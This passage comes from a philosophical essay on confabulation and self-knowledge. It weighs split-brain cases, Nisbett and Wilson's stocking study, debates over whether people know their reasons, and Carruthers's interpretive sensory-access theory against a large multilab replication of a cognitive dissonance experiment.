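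If they are right, the shovel story does not involve a failure of introspection within either hemisphere. Each hemisphere may know its own reasons, and P.S. went wrong only in speaking for both. But LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. Gazzaniga has since written that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language, which limits how many patients could take tests with written commands.

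Researchers also dispute how separate the hemispheres are. The 2023 study *Visual integration across fixation* tested DDC, a split-brain patient. He was very poor at matching two items on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, though he was confident he was doing well. Yet he could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. The study concludes that his conscious processing was still unified.

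Some connections between the hemispheres survive the operation. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* points out that both hemispheres remain attached to the same brain stem, and that an emotional picture shown to one can still affect the other's judgments. Patients also give themselves hints. When Gazzaniga flashed a green light to the right hemisphere of a patient called N.G., she might guess "red". Her right hemisphere, which had seen green, could hear the wrong answer, and she would twitch slightly and then change her guess. These routes can carry a mood or a warning that something is wrong, but it is hard to see how P.S. could have used them to learn about a snow scene in time to explain the shovel.

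### From a split brain to a whole one

Gazzaniga does not rely only on patients' explanations to extend the interpreter to everyone. In one experiment, people guessed whether a light would appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. The best strategy is always to guess "top", which is right 80 per cent of the time. People instead look for a pattern, and guess "top" about as often as the light appears there. Their expected accuracy is then

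0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68 per cent. In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere uses the better strategy. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern, as healthy people do, and always has a theory when someone asks what it is doing. The left hemisphere also produces more false memories than the right, and brain scans of healthy people show activity in left frontal areas when they recall things that did not happen.

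These results make it plausible that healthy people have the same explanation-seeking process. But people in the first experiment were trying to explain a light, and people in the others were remembering past events. So someone who sees patterns in random flashes may still know why she chose the hospital job.

P.S. had to guess because the snow scene could not reach his speaking hemisphere. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* (2019) describes how, in healthy people, information passes from the right hemisphere to the left, which interprets and labels it. A healthy person in the chicken test would see both pictures and say that the shovel was for the snow. She might still be interpreting herself, but she would have the relevant evidence.

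A small remnant of the corpus callosum may be enough to keep the two hemispheres working together. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, published in 2025, describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part at the back of the corpus callosum in place. On tasks that normally reveal a split brain, BT did as well as people who had never had surgery. These tasks test what people see, feel and do with their hands, so they do not show whether reasons would pass between the hemispheres as easily as pictures. But BT's case is a reason not to treat a fully split brain as a slightly exaggerated version of an ordinary one.

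The surgery may also cause some of the confabulation. According to *Hemispheric disparity theory*, the interpreter appears when the left hemisphere loses the right hemisphere's help in building a picture of reality, and the left hemisphere's judgments can then become disconnected from the processes that test them against the facts. This resembles Hirstein's idea that clinical confabulation requires both missing information and a failure to check. Joe seems to have noticed that he lacked information, while DDC's misplaced confidence suggests that he sometimes did not. If disconnection weakens checking, healthy people should invent explanations less readily than these patients, even when they lack the same information.

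P.S.'s case doesn't rule out that people guess only when they lack access to their real reasons. A driver whose satnav has failed may guess the way fluently and never admit she is lost, but that tells us little about how she finds her way when it works. To show that the interpreter produces all our explanations, Gazzaniga would need evidence from cases where the speaker had access to the real reason.

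His reply is that gaps are common in healthy brains too. He thinks the brain consists of many separate systems whose impulses and emotions we constantly turn into a story. If no part of the brain ever represented the position of a pair of stockings as a reason for preferring it, the corpus callosum cannot carry that reason to the left hemisphere. The shoppers who chose the right-hand pair may have had a gap of this kind and filled it much as P.S. did. However, researchers have to look for such gaps one influence at a time, because an intact corpus callosum neither creates them nor rules them out.

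## Do people get their reasons wrong, or only the causes?

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers left out a cause of their choice, but it is less clear whether they also gave the wrong reason when they praised the knit.

Suppose a shopper called Ruth picks the pair on the far right and says, "It was the knit." She may have handled the four pairs in turn and found that the last one felt finer. It felt finer only because it came last, but she did choose it for its knit. Or she may have had a different reason, for example that the last pair was no worse than the others and was already in her hand, and thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked. Or perhaps she had no reason at all. She could not tell the pairs apart, and when someone wanted an answer, she reached for the one on the right.

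In all three cases, Ruth does not know that position influenced her. But in the case where the last pair really felt finer to her, she is right about her motivating reason and wrong only about the stockings. In the other two, she is wrong about her reason too. Calling her answer a confabulation doesn't settle which mistake she made, because Bortolotti's definition covers both.

### Professor Moody's grades

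In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) argues that psychologists confuse a person's reason for choosing something with the reason why the person chose it. BSE may be the reason why a cow died, but the cow had no reason for dying. Similarly, the colour of a package may be the reason why a woman chose a product without being her reason for choosing it.

Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading although he sincerely believes that he grades on merit. In one mood, he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he would have found it imaginative. The mood explains why he sees the reference as a fault, but he acts on the supposed fault, and if he says so he is right about his reason. Sandis thinks the stockings case may have worked the same way, with a pair's position making it seem smoother. The shopper would then have made up a fact about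 the stockings, but she would still have given her real reason for choosing them.

Nisbett and Wilson also seem to think that position is not a shopper's reason. They say that people who knew position was affecting their evaluations would try to overcome the effect, and nobody tries to overcome a consideration they are happy to base a choice on.

Sandis also complains that Wilson and Nisbett (1978) switch between asking about "reasons", "influences" and "factors". A shopper asked "why?" may think she is being asked for her reason, and leave out position because it was not one. But almost everyone also denied the influence when interviewers asked about position directly. Sandis wonders what the interviewers asked, since a shopper might have denied only that position affected the quality of the stockings. The ambiguity may excuse the shoppers' talk about the knit, but it does not show that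 they understood what had influenced their choice.

Whether biased people know their own reasons can depend on whether the belief they cite came before or after their preference. Sandis describes Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from a gender bias he does not know he has. Sandis says that Frank knows his reason. A blog post, *Confabulation*, concludes that the director who hired Tim over Arya is mistaken about the reasons for the preference. Frank's bias gave him a belief about typing, and he acted on it, whereas the director's preference came from bias and the belief about Tim's merits came later. The stories specify this order, but with a real employer we would have to find it out. Sandis thinks the difference may matter in law too, because whether a biased act counts as a hate crime could depend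 on the person's reasons.

### Would she have chosen it anyway?

Sandis proposes that a stated reason was idle if the person would have done the same thing whatever she took her reason to be. He applies this test to a story from Vance Packard's 1957 book on advertising, *The Hidden Persuaders*. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes. The women reported that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and sometimes ruined clothes, the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty, and the one in the third box was "fine" or "wonderful". A woman who then bought the third kind would do so because she thought it cleaned better, and the box would influence her only by giving her that belief.

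Sandis holds that the evidence on packaging and position in general confirms this pattern, but that claim is too strong for position. Nisbett and Wilson did not tell any shoppers that the stockings were identical, so nobody knows whether they would still have preferred those on the right if they had known. The cafeteria customers in Nakajima and colleagues' study who favoured the right-hand chopsticks presumably did not think them better. Position can therefore influence a choice without creating a belief about quality, although it may have created one in the stocking study.

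Sandis claims that psychologists have not shown that people are systematically wrong about their reasons when they have some. But he accepts that people invent reasons when they had none, as hypnotised people do when they explain what they did on command. He says the same of participants in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's studies, who condemned harmless violations of taboos, offered and abandoned one reason after another, and still would not change their minds. He is inclined to count choice blindness as another example.

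### Why this pair and not that one?

The best reply to Sandis is that the stockings were identical. A motivating reason for choosing one pair should help to explain why the person chose it over the others. If Ruth thought only that her pair had a fine knit, that doesn't explain her choice, because the same was true of the three pairs she rejected. She must have thought that its knit was *finer*. That belief was false, but a false belief can still be a motivating reason, as Othello's was. So Sandis has to say that the shoppers already believed in a non-existent difference when they chose.

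Keeling finds this unlikely. People may come to see a difference once they have chosen, but it would be odd for them to see one among identical items from the start. She adds that even a shopper who did choose because of the apparent sheerness gives it too much weight when she explains her choice. Nisbett came close to this position in a 1980 book with Lee Ross. They allowed that the shoppers may have had the reasons they gave, but called their causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete". This is a much weaker charge than saying the shoppers made up their reasons, since a driver who says she braked because the light turned red has also given an incomplete causal analysis.

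Seeing a difference between identical things may not be so odd. Packard's housewives apparently did, though a marketing anecdote in a popular book is weak evidence. Asking people which stockings were of the best quality, as the interviewers did, also suggested that one pair was better. Someone who handles thin fabric looking for a difference may well feel one.

Newell and Shanks suggest how the shoppers could have chosen by quality without thinking the last pair was better. Shoppers who looked along the row and followed the rule "prefer the current pair if it is no worse than the previous one" would end up with the last pair, and Newell and Shanks think they would be quite correct to name quality as the basis of their choice. But if everyone had followed this rule and found the pairs equal, all 52 would have chosen the last pair, and only about 21 did. The other 31 or so must have used a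 different rule or judged the last pair worse than the one before it. And a shopper who did follow the rule would mislead us if she praised the knit of the last pair, because she had found only that it was no worse.

About six people chose the leftmost pair, against the general trend, so the position effect can hardly explain their choices. If they praised the knit, their answers are just as puzzling as Ruth's. The puzzle comes from the stockings being identical, so it would remain even if the choices had been spread evenly along the row.

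Antony (2014) argues in *Degraded conditions* that the shoppers had no reason for their choice, so introspection had nothing to find. Their mistakes therefore tell us little about people who do choose for a reason, just as mistakes made in dim light tell us little about colour vision in good light. Sandis also defends people's knowledge of their reasons, but says the shoppers had a reason and reported it. A problem for Antony's account is that the shoppers do not seem to have noticed that they had no reason. If people cannot tell when they are in degraded conditions, they will not know when to distrust their own explanations, and everyday life includes many choices between things that are nearly the same.

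### The wrong target and the wrong mechanism

*Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, says that those who use the stocking study against introspection commit two fallacies. First, they look for the wrong target, because they expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process when it could only reveal the process itself. Second, they pick the wrong mechanism, because they treat reasoning and looking back on a decision as introspection.

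The complaint about targets is reasonable. Ruth might know that she compared the pairs and found the last one finer, without knowing what made it feel that way. Newell and Shanks give a similar example. Your mother once told you that spinach is a good source of iron, so you now believe it is healthy and order it. You can explain your order correctly even if you have forgotten what she said.

Like the woman who took the hospital job on a sunny day, Ruth could not have detected the influence by looking inward. Hogarth (2014), in *Automatic processes, emotions, and the causal field*, asks whether we should look for the causes of a choice from the investigator's point of view or the participant's. From Ruth's point of view, position did not vary, so she had nothing to compare.

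This defence works only if the comparison took place. If Ruth had no reason and thought of the knit only afterwards, she is wrong about the decision process itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal.

The complaint about mechanisms applies to true answers as well as false ones. Ruth answered after she had chosen, so a false answer could be the fault of her memory or reasoning. A true answer could also come from memory or reasoning, so it would be no evidence for introspection. People give nearly all their everyday explanations after the event. If introspection covers only what they notice while choosing, the stocking study doesn't count against it, but we should still be cautious about what people tell us afterwards.

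### Why not just say "no reason"?

Keeling assumes that the shoppers generally had no reason and asks why they did not say so. She answers that we think we ought to know our reasons for our attitudes. If I tell you that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and you ask why I think so, you expect me to say something like "I looked it up". You would find fault with "no reason", and also with "a reliable website says so, but that's not why I believe it". Nobody needs a reason for craving a Bakewell tart, however, and we excuse people who have forgotten how they learned something. But people asked why they prefer one product to another usually feel that they should have a reason.

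She uses the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory of self-deception to explain how the wish to have met this obligation leads people to confabulate. A wish makes favourable evidence more vivid and easier to recall, and leads us to look for more of it. So a shopper who wants to have had a reason will readily think of the knit and focus less on the fact that the pairs look the same.

Keeling thinks a theory of confabulation should explain three facts. First, people invent motivating reasons rather than mere causes. In the study that secretly reversed people's moral opinions, a participant defended the reversed view by saying that no one should have to get hurt, not that her parents had drummed it into her. Second, people invent reasons even when nobody will read them, so they cannot just be avoiding the embarrassment of saying "I don't know". Third, they invent reasons more readily for their own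 attitudes than for other people's.

Keeling uses this last claim against Carruthers, Nisbett and Wilson, because if we interpret ourselves as we interpret others, we should make similar mistakes about both. Supporters of inference can answer that we have extra evidence about ourselves, such as passing thoughts and feelings, and that it sometimes misleads us. Keeling replies that some of this evidence should have warned the shoppers that they had no reason. She also cites a 2007 experiment in which Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler told some participants what another person was thinking while judging a test. This made almost no difference to how biased they thought that person was.

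*Confabulating Reasons* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, 2019) offers a rival explanation that does not appeal to obligation. It traces confabulation to a mental mechanism that specialises in producing arguments rather than tracking causes. This would explain why people cite the knit, which supports their choice, rather than the pair's position at the end of the row, which does not. If the mechanism operates by habit, it could also work when nobody is listening. It might also favour people's own case, since they need to defend their own opinions more often than other people's. To decide between the two accounts, researchers could tell some shoppers that many people just pick a pair, and that saying so is a perfectly good answer. If these shoppers invented reasons much less often, that would support Keeling's account, though some might only be giving the answer they were offered.

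### The fact nobody has tested

Keeling admits that nobody has directly tested whether people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others. She relies on two sets of studies about related questions.

In one study by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what each side had done. Other participants then explained the same behaviour from these descriptions. People gave more motivating reasons for their own behaviour, while the observers gave more mere causes. But the study counted true and false explanations together, and someone who remembers her reasons will naturally mention more of them than someone who has only heard the story. The difference could therefore come from better knowledge rather than a greater tendency to invent reasons.

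A 2002 study by Pronin and colleagues is more relevant. They gave pairs of people a supposed test of social intelligence, then told one member of each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those told they had done well had a higher opinion of the test. When the researchers explained that people tend to judge a test by how well they did on it, participants saw this bias more readily in the other person than in themselves. Keeling supposes that, if asked, participants would have invented reasons for their own opinion of the test and named the bias as the cause of the other person's. That seems plausible, but the researchers did not ask them to explain either opinion.

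Other evidence is mixed. According to Nisbett and Wilson, outsiders who heard about Latané and Darley's helping experiments overlooked the influence of bystanders both on other people and on themselves. But Keeling describes a case where participants accepted that an experimenter might have manipulated other people's tolerance of electric shocks, but not their own.

A simple, direct test would be to film shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings and ask viewers, who also believe the pairs differ, why each shopper chose that pair. If viewers say "the knit" as often as the shoppers do, Keeling's argument against inference loses its main support. If they more often say "it was the nearest" or "no reason", her argument gains some support. Even that result would not settle the question in her favor, because she accepts that a wish to have had a reason might work by distorting an ordinary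 inference.

### From an obligation to special access

Keeling then argues that confabulation is some evidence that we have a distinctive way of knowing our reasons. People behave as if they were obliged to know them, and the simplest explanation is that they are. Some philosophers, such as Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle, hold that this kind of obligation comes with being a rational agent, who forms attitudes for reasons and does not just find them in herself. On this view, I find out whether I believe that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua by considering whether it is. Keeling suggests that I can similarly find out why I believe it by considering what reasons there are to believe it, an idea she develops in *The transparency method and knowing our reasons* (2019). In *Knowing our Reasons* (2021), she argues that people at least sometimes learn their reasons in a distinctive, first-personal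 way. In *Knowing why* (2018), Cox also holds that Nisbett and Wilson overlooked an explanation of their findings on which people know some of their reasons without inference.

The argument from obligation is weak. Most people could be wrong about what they owe one another. And even if we ought to know our reasons, that doesn't mean we have a special way of knowing them. A doctor, for example, ought to be able to explain a diagnosis but may have reached it by ordinary inference from the symptoms.

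The proposed method would also give Ruth the wrong answer if she had chosen for no reason. She would ask herself what is good about this pair, think of the knit, and report it as her reason. Considering the reasons for a choice reveals a person's own reason only if she chose for one of those reasons. So the method might be peculiar to the first person and still produce confabulation.

Keeling can accept much of this. She allows that, like Byrne's clairvoyant, we may have a distinctive way of knowing without being more reliable. But she acknowledges that it is hard to explain why people with a special method for knowing their reasons would fall back on inference when they have no reason. They would seem to need to know already that there was no reason to find. She tentatively suggests that the special method itself depends on unconscious inferences, as vision does. We simply see that a cup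 is nearer than a plate, although the brain has to work it out. Carruthers rejects this suggestion, which would be hard to test because both sides would then expect misleading evidence to produce false reports. Keeling has shown that confabulation is compatible with distinctive access to our reasons, but she has given only slight evidence that we have it.

### An experiment with stockings

To find out what happened to Ruth, researchers would need to know what shoppers were thinking before anyone asked them to explain their choices. They could show four groups of shoppers rows of four identical pairs. One group would think aloud while choosing, as Ericsson and Simon recommend. Another would rate the knit of every pair without choosing any. A third would learn that the pairs were identical before picking one to take home. A fourth would choose in silence, without being told that the pairs were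 identical, to check that thinking aloud does not change the choices. The three accounts of Ruth's answer predict different results.

| | The pair felt finer | She had another reason | She had no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts before choosing | The finer knit of the chosen pair | Something else, such as "no worse than the last one" | Nothing in favour of the chosen pair |
| Ratings of the knit | Higher for the pairs that people tend to choose | The same for every position | The same for every position |
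| Position effect when shoppers know the pairs are identical | Much weaker | Still there | Still there |

The ratings and the warning should show whether position works by making some stockings seem better. They cannot distinguish a shopper who had another reason from one who had none, and a shopper may have had a reason without saying it aloud. To tell these shoppers apart, researchers could use the method of Morris and colleagues and give each person a hundred rows, including some in which the pairs really differ. They would also vary the order in which people handle the pairs, so that the last pair is often not the rightmost.

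Someone who keeps the latest pair unless it is worse should nearly always choose the last one she handled when the pairs are identical, wherever it lies. She should also say yes if asked whether she used such a rule. Someone who picks for no reason should choose less regularly among identical pairs, but switch to the finer knit when there is one. If she then cites the knit in both cases, with equal confidence, she is right about her reason in the rows with a finer pair and has made one up in the rows of identical pairs, without noticing the difference.

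## Does confabulation show that we have no direct access to our beliefs and desires?

Ruth may be wrong about why she picked the stockings on the right, but nothing so far suggests that she is wrong about preferring them. Carruthers argues that people also make mistakes about which attitudes they have. He thinks the best explanation is that we never have direct access to our beliefs, intentions or decisions, even when we are right about them.

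### One faculty for every mind

We can work out what other people think from what they say and do, usually so quickly that we don't notice. Psychologists call this ability mindreading. Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory, which he summarises in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, says that we know our own attitudes through the same mental faculty. This faculty makes the same assumptions about us as about other people, for example that people know what they have seen and prefer what they choose.

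The faculty receives only what the brain makes widely available to its other systems. That includes sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not beliefs or decisions. When the words "I must ring my sister" run through a woman's head, only she can hear them, but she interprets them much as she would if a friend had said them, and so comes to believe that she intends to ring.

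Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, explains why Carruthers denies that an inner sentence is itself a decision, which we could know just by hearing the sentence. A smoker who says inwardly "I'll stop smoking" will not stop unless she also understands the sentence, takes it to be about her, and has decided to do what it says. The decision is therefore separate from the sentence, and she has to infer it. Carruthers concludes that hardly any of our attitudes are conscious. He makes a few exceptions, such as the judgment that one is seeing a red tomato and the felt part of a desire.

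If this is right, it is puzzling that we do not seem to be interpreting ourselves. Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty uses two shortcuts. It assumes that someone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and that someone who thinks she is not in it is not. These assumptions save time when we interpret other people, but when we apply them to ourselves, they leave no room for doubt, so we do not check. We also rarely notice ambiguities in our inner speech. If you tell yourself that you need to go to the bank, you do not think of a riverbank, because you have already been thinking about money.

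### Carruthers's argument

The case for ISA theory combines five claims:

1. People sometimes sincerely attribute to themselves attitudes that they do not have.
2. They cannot tell when they are doing this, and it seems to them that they simply know.
3. They make the same mistakes about other people, in response to the same misleading cues.
4. The mistakes concern ordinary, current thoughts, in situations where direct access should have worked if we had it.
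5. A single mechanism that explains both our mistakes and our successes is better than two mechanisms.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so to block it, a rival theory only has to explain the same facts equally well. Carruthers needs the second claim to undermine a common reason for believing in direct access, that we feel as if we have it. In his example, a split-brain patient named Joe obeyed a command to walk that only his right hemisphere had seen. As Peters tells it, Joe promptly explained that he wanted a Coke. Joe seemed to know his own intention. Carruthers says that, for all we can tell, we may be no different.

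But Joe's mistake is at least partly about why he got up. Most of the evidence from the stocking, word-pair and split-brain studies also concerns causes or reasons. Even choice blindness doesn't fully support Carruthers's conclusion. He argues that if people had known which feature of a face attracted them, they would have noticed when it was gone. This suggests they did not know what they liked about the face, but they may still have known that they liked it.

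A recent example has the same weakness. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of intentionality*, describes a hiker who panics and runs when a bear appears, and later explains, "I really wanted to get away." Carruthers says this is false, because fear triggered the running automatically, without any goal. If so, she is wrong that a desire made her run, but she may still have wanted to get away.

### Essays in favour of higher fees

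Carruthers's main illustration of mistakes about current attitudes comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenter leads some to believe they have little choice, perhaps by reminding them that they have already agreed to take part. Others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, everyone answers a question about the rise.

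In the experiments Carruthers cites, students who felt they had a choice about writing an essay against their own view expressed much less opposition to the essay's position than before, and some expressed support. The other students' views did not change. The two groups usually argued equally well, so the difference did not come from better arguments. Other experiments suggest that freely arguing against one's own view feels bad, and that the feeling fades once people express an opinion closer to the one they argued for.

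The order of the questions also matters. When the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, students say it is of little importance, although they rated it as very important a few weeks earlier. They then oppose the rise as strongly as ever and accept a high degree of responsibility for what they wrote. They seem to use the first available way of feeling better.

In Carruthers's explanation, a student's mindreading faculty registers that she has freely done something bad, and she feels uneasy. When she reads the question about fees, she silently tries out several answers, and each one makes her feel better or worse. Saying that she does not mind the rise makes the essay seem less bad, so she gives that answer. She then hears herself give it and concludes that she does not mind the rise. But she still opposes it, so she is now wrong about her own belief.

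Carruthers argues that if she had direct access to her belief, she would know that she was lying, and that ought to make her feel worse. The question was about that belief, so it should have brought the belief to mind. He sees no good reason why she would then be unable to access it.

### Did the students change their minds?

In the exchange that follows Carruthers's essay, the philosopher Dominic Murphy offers a simpler reading. On this reading, the students first opposed the rise, came to oppose it less, and then reported their new opinion correctly. They were wrong only about what had changed their minds. Murphy agrees with Carruthers that we have no special faculty for knowing ourselves, but does not think these experiments show it.

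Carruthers replies that the students cannot have changed their minds before the questions began, because they would then have expressed the new opinion whichever question came first. Any change of mind must therefore have come from the question about fees, which would have had to remove one belief and create another, and he knows of no mechanism that would do this. Murphy answers that people change their minds for irrational reasons all the time, and that relieving discomfort could be one of them, but Carruthers thinks this labels the change without explaining how it happens.

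But a mechanism is not hard to imagine. A student has just written several arguments for higher fees and feels uneasy about it. When someone asks what she thinks, she reconsiders, and the arguments in her essay seem better than they did because it would be a relief to agree with them. A question about importance could similarly make her reconsider how much the issue matters, and once she felt better she would have no need to revise anything else. This would explain the effect of question order equally well as Carruthers's account. On both accounts, she tries out answers and settles on one that feels right, but the accounts differ on whether she has made up her mind or only chosen what to say.

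Researchers could test later whether she still held the old belief, for example by asking her to sign a petition against the rise. If she signed, that would be some evidence that she had kept the belief, though she might have changed her mind twice. If she refused, Carruthers could say that she remembered her answer and wanted to be consistent.

People's memories of their earlier opinions might also help. In 1970, Bem and McConnell reported that people who had written such essays remembered their earlier opinion as similar to their current one. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) notes that this happened even when their opinion had recently shifted. *Dissonance-induced false memories* (Rodriguez and Strange, 2014) cites later research with the same kind of essay in which dissonance distorted memory.

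If the students really changed their minds, many of them apparently did not notice, which is a problem for the view that we are always aware of changing our minds. But a person could have direct access to what she believes now and still have to guess what she believed last week. Carruthers can say that the students heard themselves express an opinion, Murphy can say that they held the new opinion, and both can say that the students then assumed they had always held it. Some students may also have wanted to seem consistent. The finding therefore fits both readings, and it comes from an experiment with only 48 people.

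### A much larger experiment

The difference between writers who were given a choice and writers who were not may not be real. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect with ten people in each condition.

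In most laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group was reminded that they could refuse, then wrote in favour of the unpopular policy. A second group was simply told to write the same kind of essay. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. The table gives average scores on nine-point scales, where higher numbers mean more freedom or more support. The last column covers only people who had also given their opinion beforehand.

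| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in favour, with a reminder | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Wrote in favour, without a reminder | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggested other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing in favour of the policy raised their scores by about half a point compared with writing about something else. The third group's scores rose too, perhaps because they started so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall.

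This result weakens Carruthers's argument in two ways. First, he holds that students feel bad because they see themselves as having freely done something wrong, so it should matter whether they felt free. Second, as Vaidis and colleagues discuss, people who spend several minutes thinking of arguments for a policy may persuade themselves, which could explain the remaining effect. If so, they changed their minds and reported the change correctly, as Murphy suggested.

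Vaidis and colleagues point out that people who argued for the policy also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, which self-persuasion does not require. But nothing indicates that these feelings changed their opinions. Among those who wrote in favour after a reminder, the people who felt worst supported the policy least. Carruthers's account might lead us to expect the opposite, though strong opponents probably felt worst and were also the hardest to persuade.

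Some critics defend the original finding by arguing that even the people without a reminder felt fairly free, so they too experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies that researchers took to support dissonance theory reported even more perceived freedom in the equivalent group. Other critics, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free people said they felt, regardless of their instructions. Those who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they felt free. But this is a correlation, and Sleegers and colleagues suggest that people with strong opinions may both feel less free to argue against them and be less willing to give them up.

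The new experiment did not test the effect of question order, because all participants gave their opinion of the policy first. The main studies supporting that effect, published by two research groups in 1995 and 2006, had between 33 and 64 participants each, according to Sleegers and colleagues' table. The effect needs a large replication of its own, because Carruthers's reply to Murphy depends on it.

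ISA theory could be true even if these essays do not support it. Carruthers also cites research on autism, schizophrenia and brain imaging, and says that the theories should be judged by how well they explain the evidence as a whole. *The Interpretive-sensory access theory of self-knowledge*, a review of the theory's first decade, covers six of its main predictions and concludes that the theory still fits the evidence. But the review appeared before the replication, which has weakened Carruthers's own chosen illustration.

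### Do people sound sure when they confabulate?

If confabulating felt different from knowing our own minds, the feeling that we have direct access would be better evidence that we do. Fiala and Nichols think it probably does feel different. When experimenters asked one person why he or she had taken more electric shock than average, the person began, "Gee, I don't really know." A typical explanation in another shock experiment was, "I guess maybe you turned the shock down." The psychologist Thalia Wheatley told Fiala and Nichols that when she asks people why they have carried out a hypnotic suggestion, they usually start with "I don't know", even if they go on to invent a reason. Joe, who was quick to explain about the Coke, said the same about his drawing of a saw.

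In research on choice blindness, however, raters found people's explanations just as certain after a swap as after an ordinary choice, so low confidence is not a general mark of confabulation. The shock question was also unusually hard, and people may hesitate over a hard question whatever method they use to answer it.

But all these people were explaining why they had done something. Carruthers's argument requires people to be confident and wrong about what they believe or want, and neither the hesitant answers nor the certainty ratings test that. Fiala and Nichols also point out that nobody had asked participants whether they thought they were introspecting or interpreting. Experimenters could ask essay writers how sure they are of their opinion on fees, and whether they knew it immediately or had to work it out.

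*Does confabulation pose a threat to first-person authority?* argues that we might still have authority about our own minds even if we can't tell when we are confabulating. On this view, authority depends on our ability to act in line with what we say about ourselves. A man who says that he wants to learn Greek and then studies every evening is entitled to be believed, however he arrived at the statement. We would lose this authority only if our words and actions regularly failed to match. This kind of authority is compatible with ISA theory, because people can act in line with what they say whether or not they have direct access to their attitudes.

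### Are the mistakes really the same?

ISA theory predicts that the cues that mislead us about other people will also mislead us about ourselves. Andreotta accepts that people sometimes attribute to themselves beliefs and intentions they do not have. But he denies that the data from choice blindness, priming and split-brain experiments contain the pattern Carruthers describes.

Such a pattern is hard to identify, as the essay experiments show. Fernández objects that we do not decide what strangers believe by asking what would make us feel better. Carruthers replies that the students do not decide what they themselves believe that way either. On his account, their discomfort affects what they say, and they then take their own words at face value, as they would take anyone else's. A listener who heard a student say that she did not mind the rise would make the same mistake. But any sincere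 misstatement would mislead a listener, whatever its cause, so this similarity is weak evidence that the student learned her opinion by listening to herself.

In other cases, we judge ourselves and others differently. The philosopher Joëlle Proust describes an experiment in which people learned pairs of items at their own pace. The longer someone spends on a pair, the less likely she is to remember it later, because difficult pairs take longest. Learners' predictions about their own memory reflected this, although none of them could say so afterwards. People who watched someone else learn assumed that more study meant better memory. Sometimes the person doing the task makes the mistake instead. People who have just recalled six childhood events rate their memory of childhood more highly than people who have recalled twelve, because finding twelve is harder, whereas an observer would be more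 impressed by someone who recalled twelve.

Carruthers answers that the learners had evidence the observers lacked. The learners' mindreading faculty could learn from their own experience that slow items are hard to remember, without making them aware of the rule. This is possible, but our evidence about ourselves nearly always differs from our evidence about other people. If ISA theory allows different mistakes whenever the evidence differs, it predicts matching mistakes only in special cases, and Carruthers would have to say in advance which cases those are.

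People can also be wrong about who has a particular belief, but they seem never to make this mistake about themselves. I might overhear someone complaining of hunger, take the voice for my friend's, and wrongly conclude that my friend thinks she is hungry. I never discover that a belief I took to be mine was really someone else's. Carruthers says this can happen, since some people with schizophrenia hear their own inner speech as another person's, so that a man may believe that Oprah Winfrey is urging him to kill his mother. The example shows that such mistakes are possible, but it comes from a severe disorder and tells us little about how the rest of us know our own beliefs.

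### One method or two?

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, and separately Alvin Goldman, have defended dual-method theories, which hold that we sometimes interpret ourselves and sometimes detect our attitudes directly. In Nichols and Stich's version, a simple mechanism takes a belief, such as that it is raining, and produces the belief that one believes it is raining. The mechanism needs no evidence from behaviour or inner speech.

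Carruthers asks these philosophers to say when each method operates, because otherwise they can credit direct access with every success and blame interpretation for every mistake. An obvious answer is that we detect what we think now, but have to interpret ourselves when someone asks about the past or about causes. This accounts for the stockings, the word pairs and the split-brain patients, but it would not account for the tuition essays if the students were wrong about their current opinions.

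Bem's own theory offers another answer. Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, but Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and McConnell as saying that people do this only to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". On this view, people who have their original opinion clearly in mind should change it less after writing an essay. Dual-method theorists can test this prediction if they can measure the strength of the internal cues separately from the mistakes. Carruthers says that opinions shift considerably even on issues people consider important, but his evidence comes from the kind of small study that the replication has put in doubt.

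Rey proposes a different account of direct access, in which the brain tags the products of its mental processes, much as computers mark files with endings such as ".doc" or ".jpg" to show what kind of program made them. These tags would help us tell a doubt from a hope. Rey accounts for confabulation by suggesting that people may overlook their tags when distracted.

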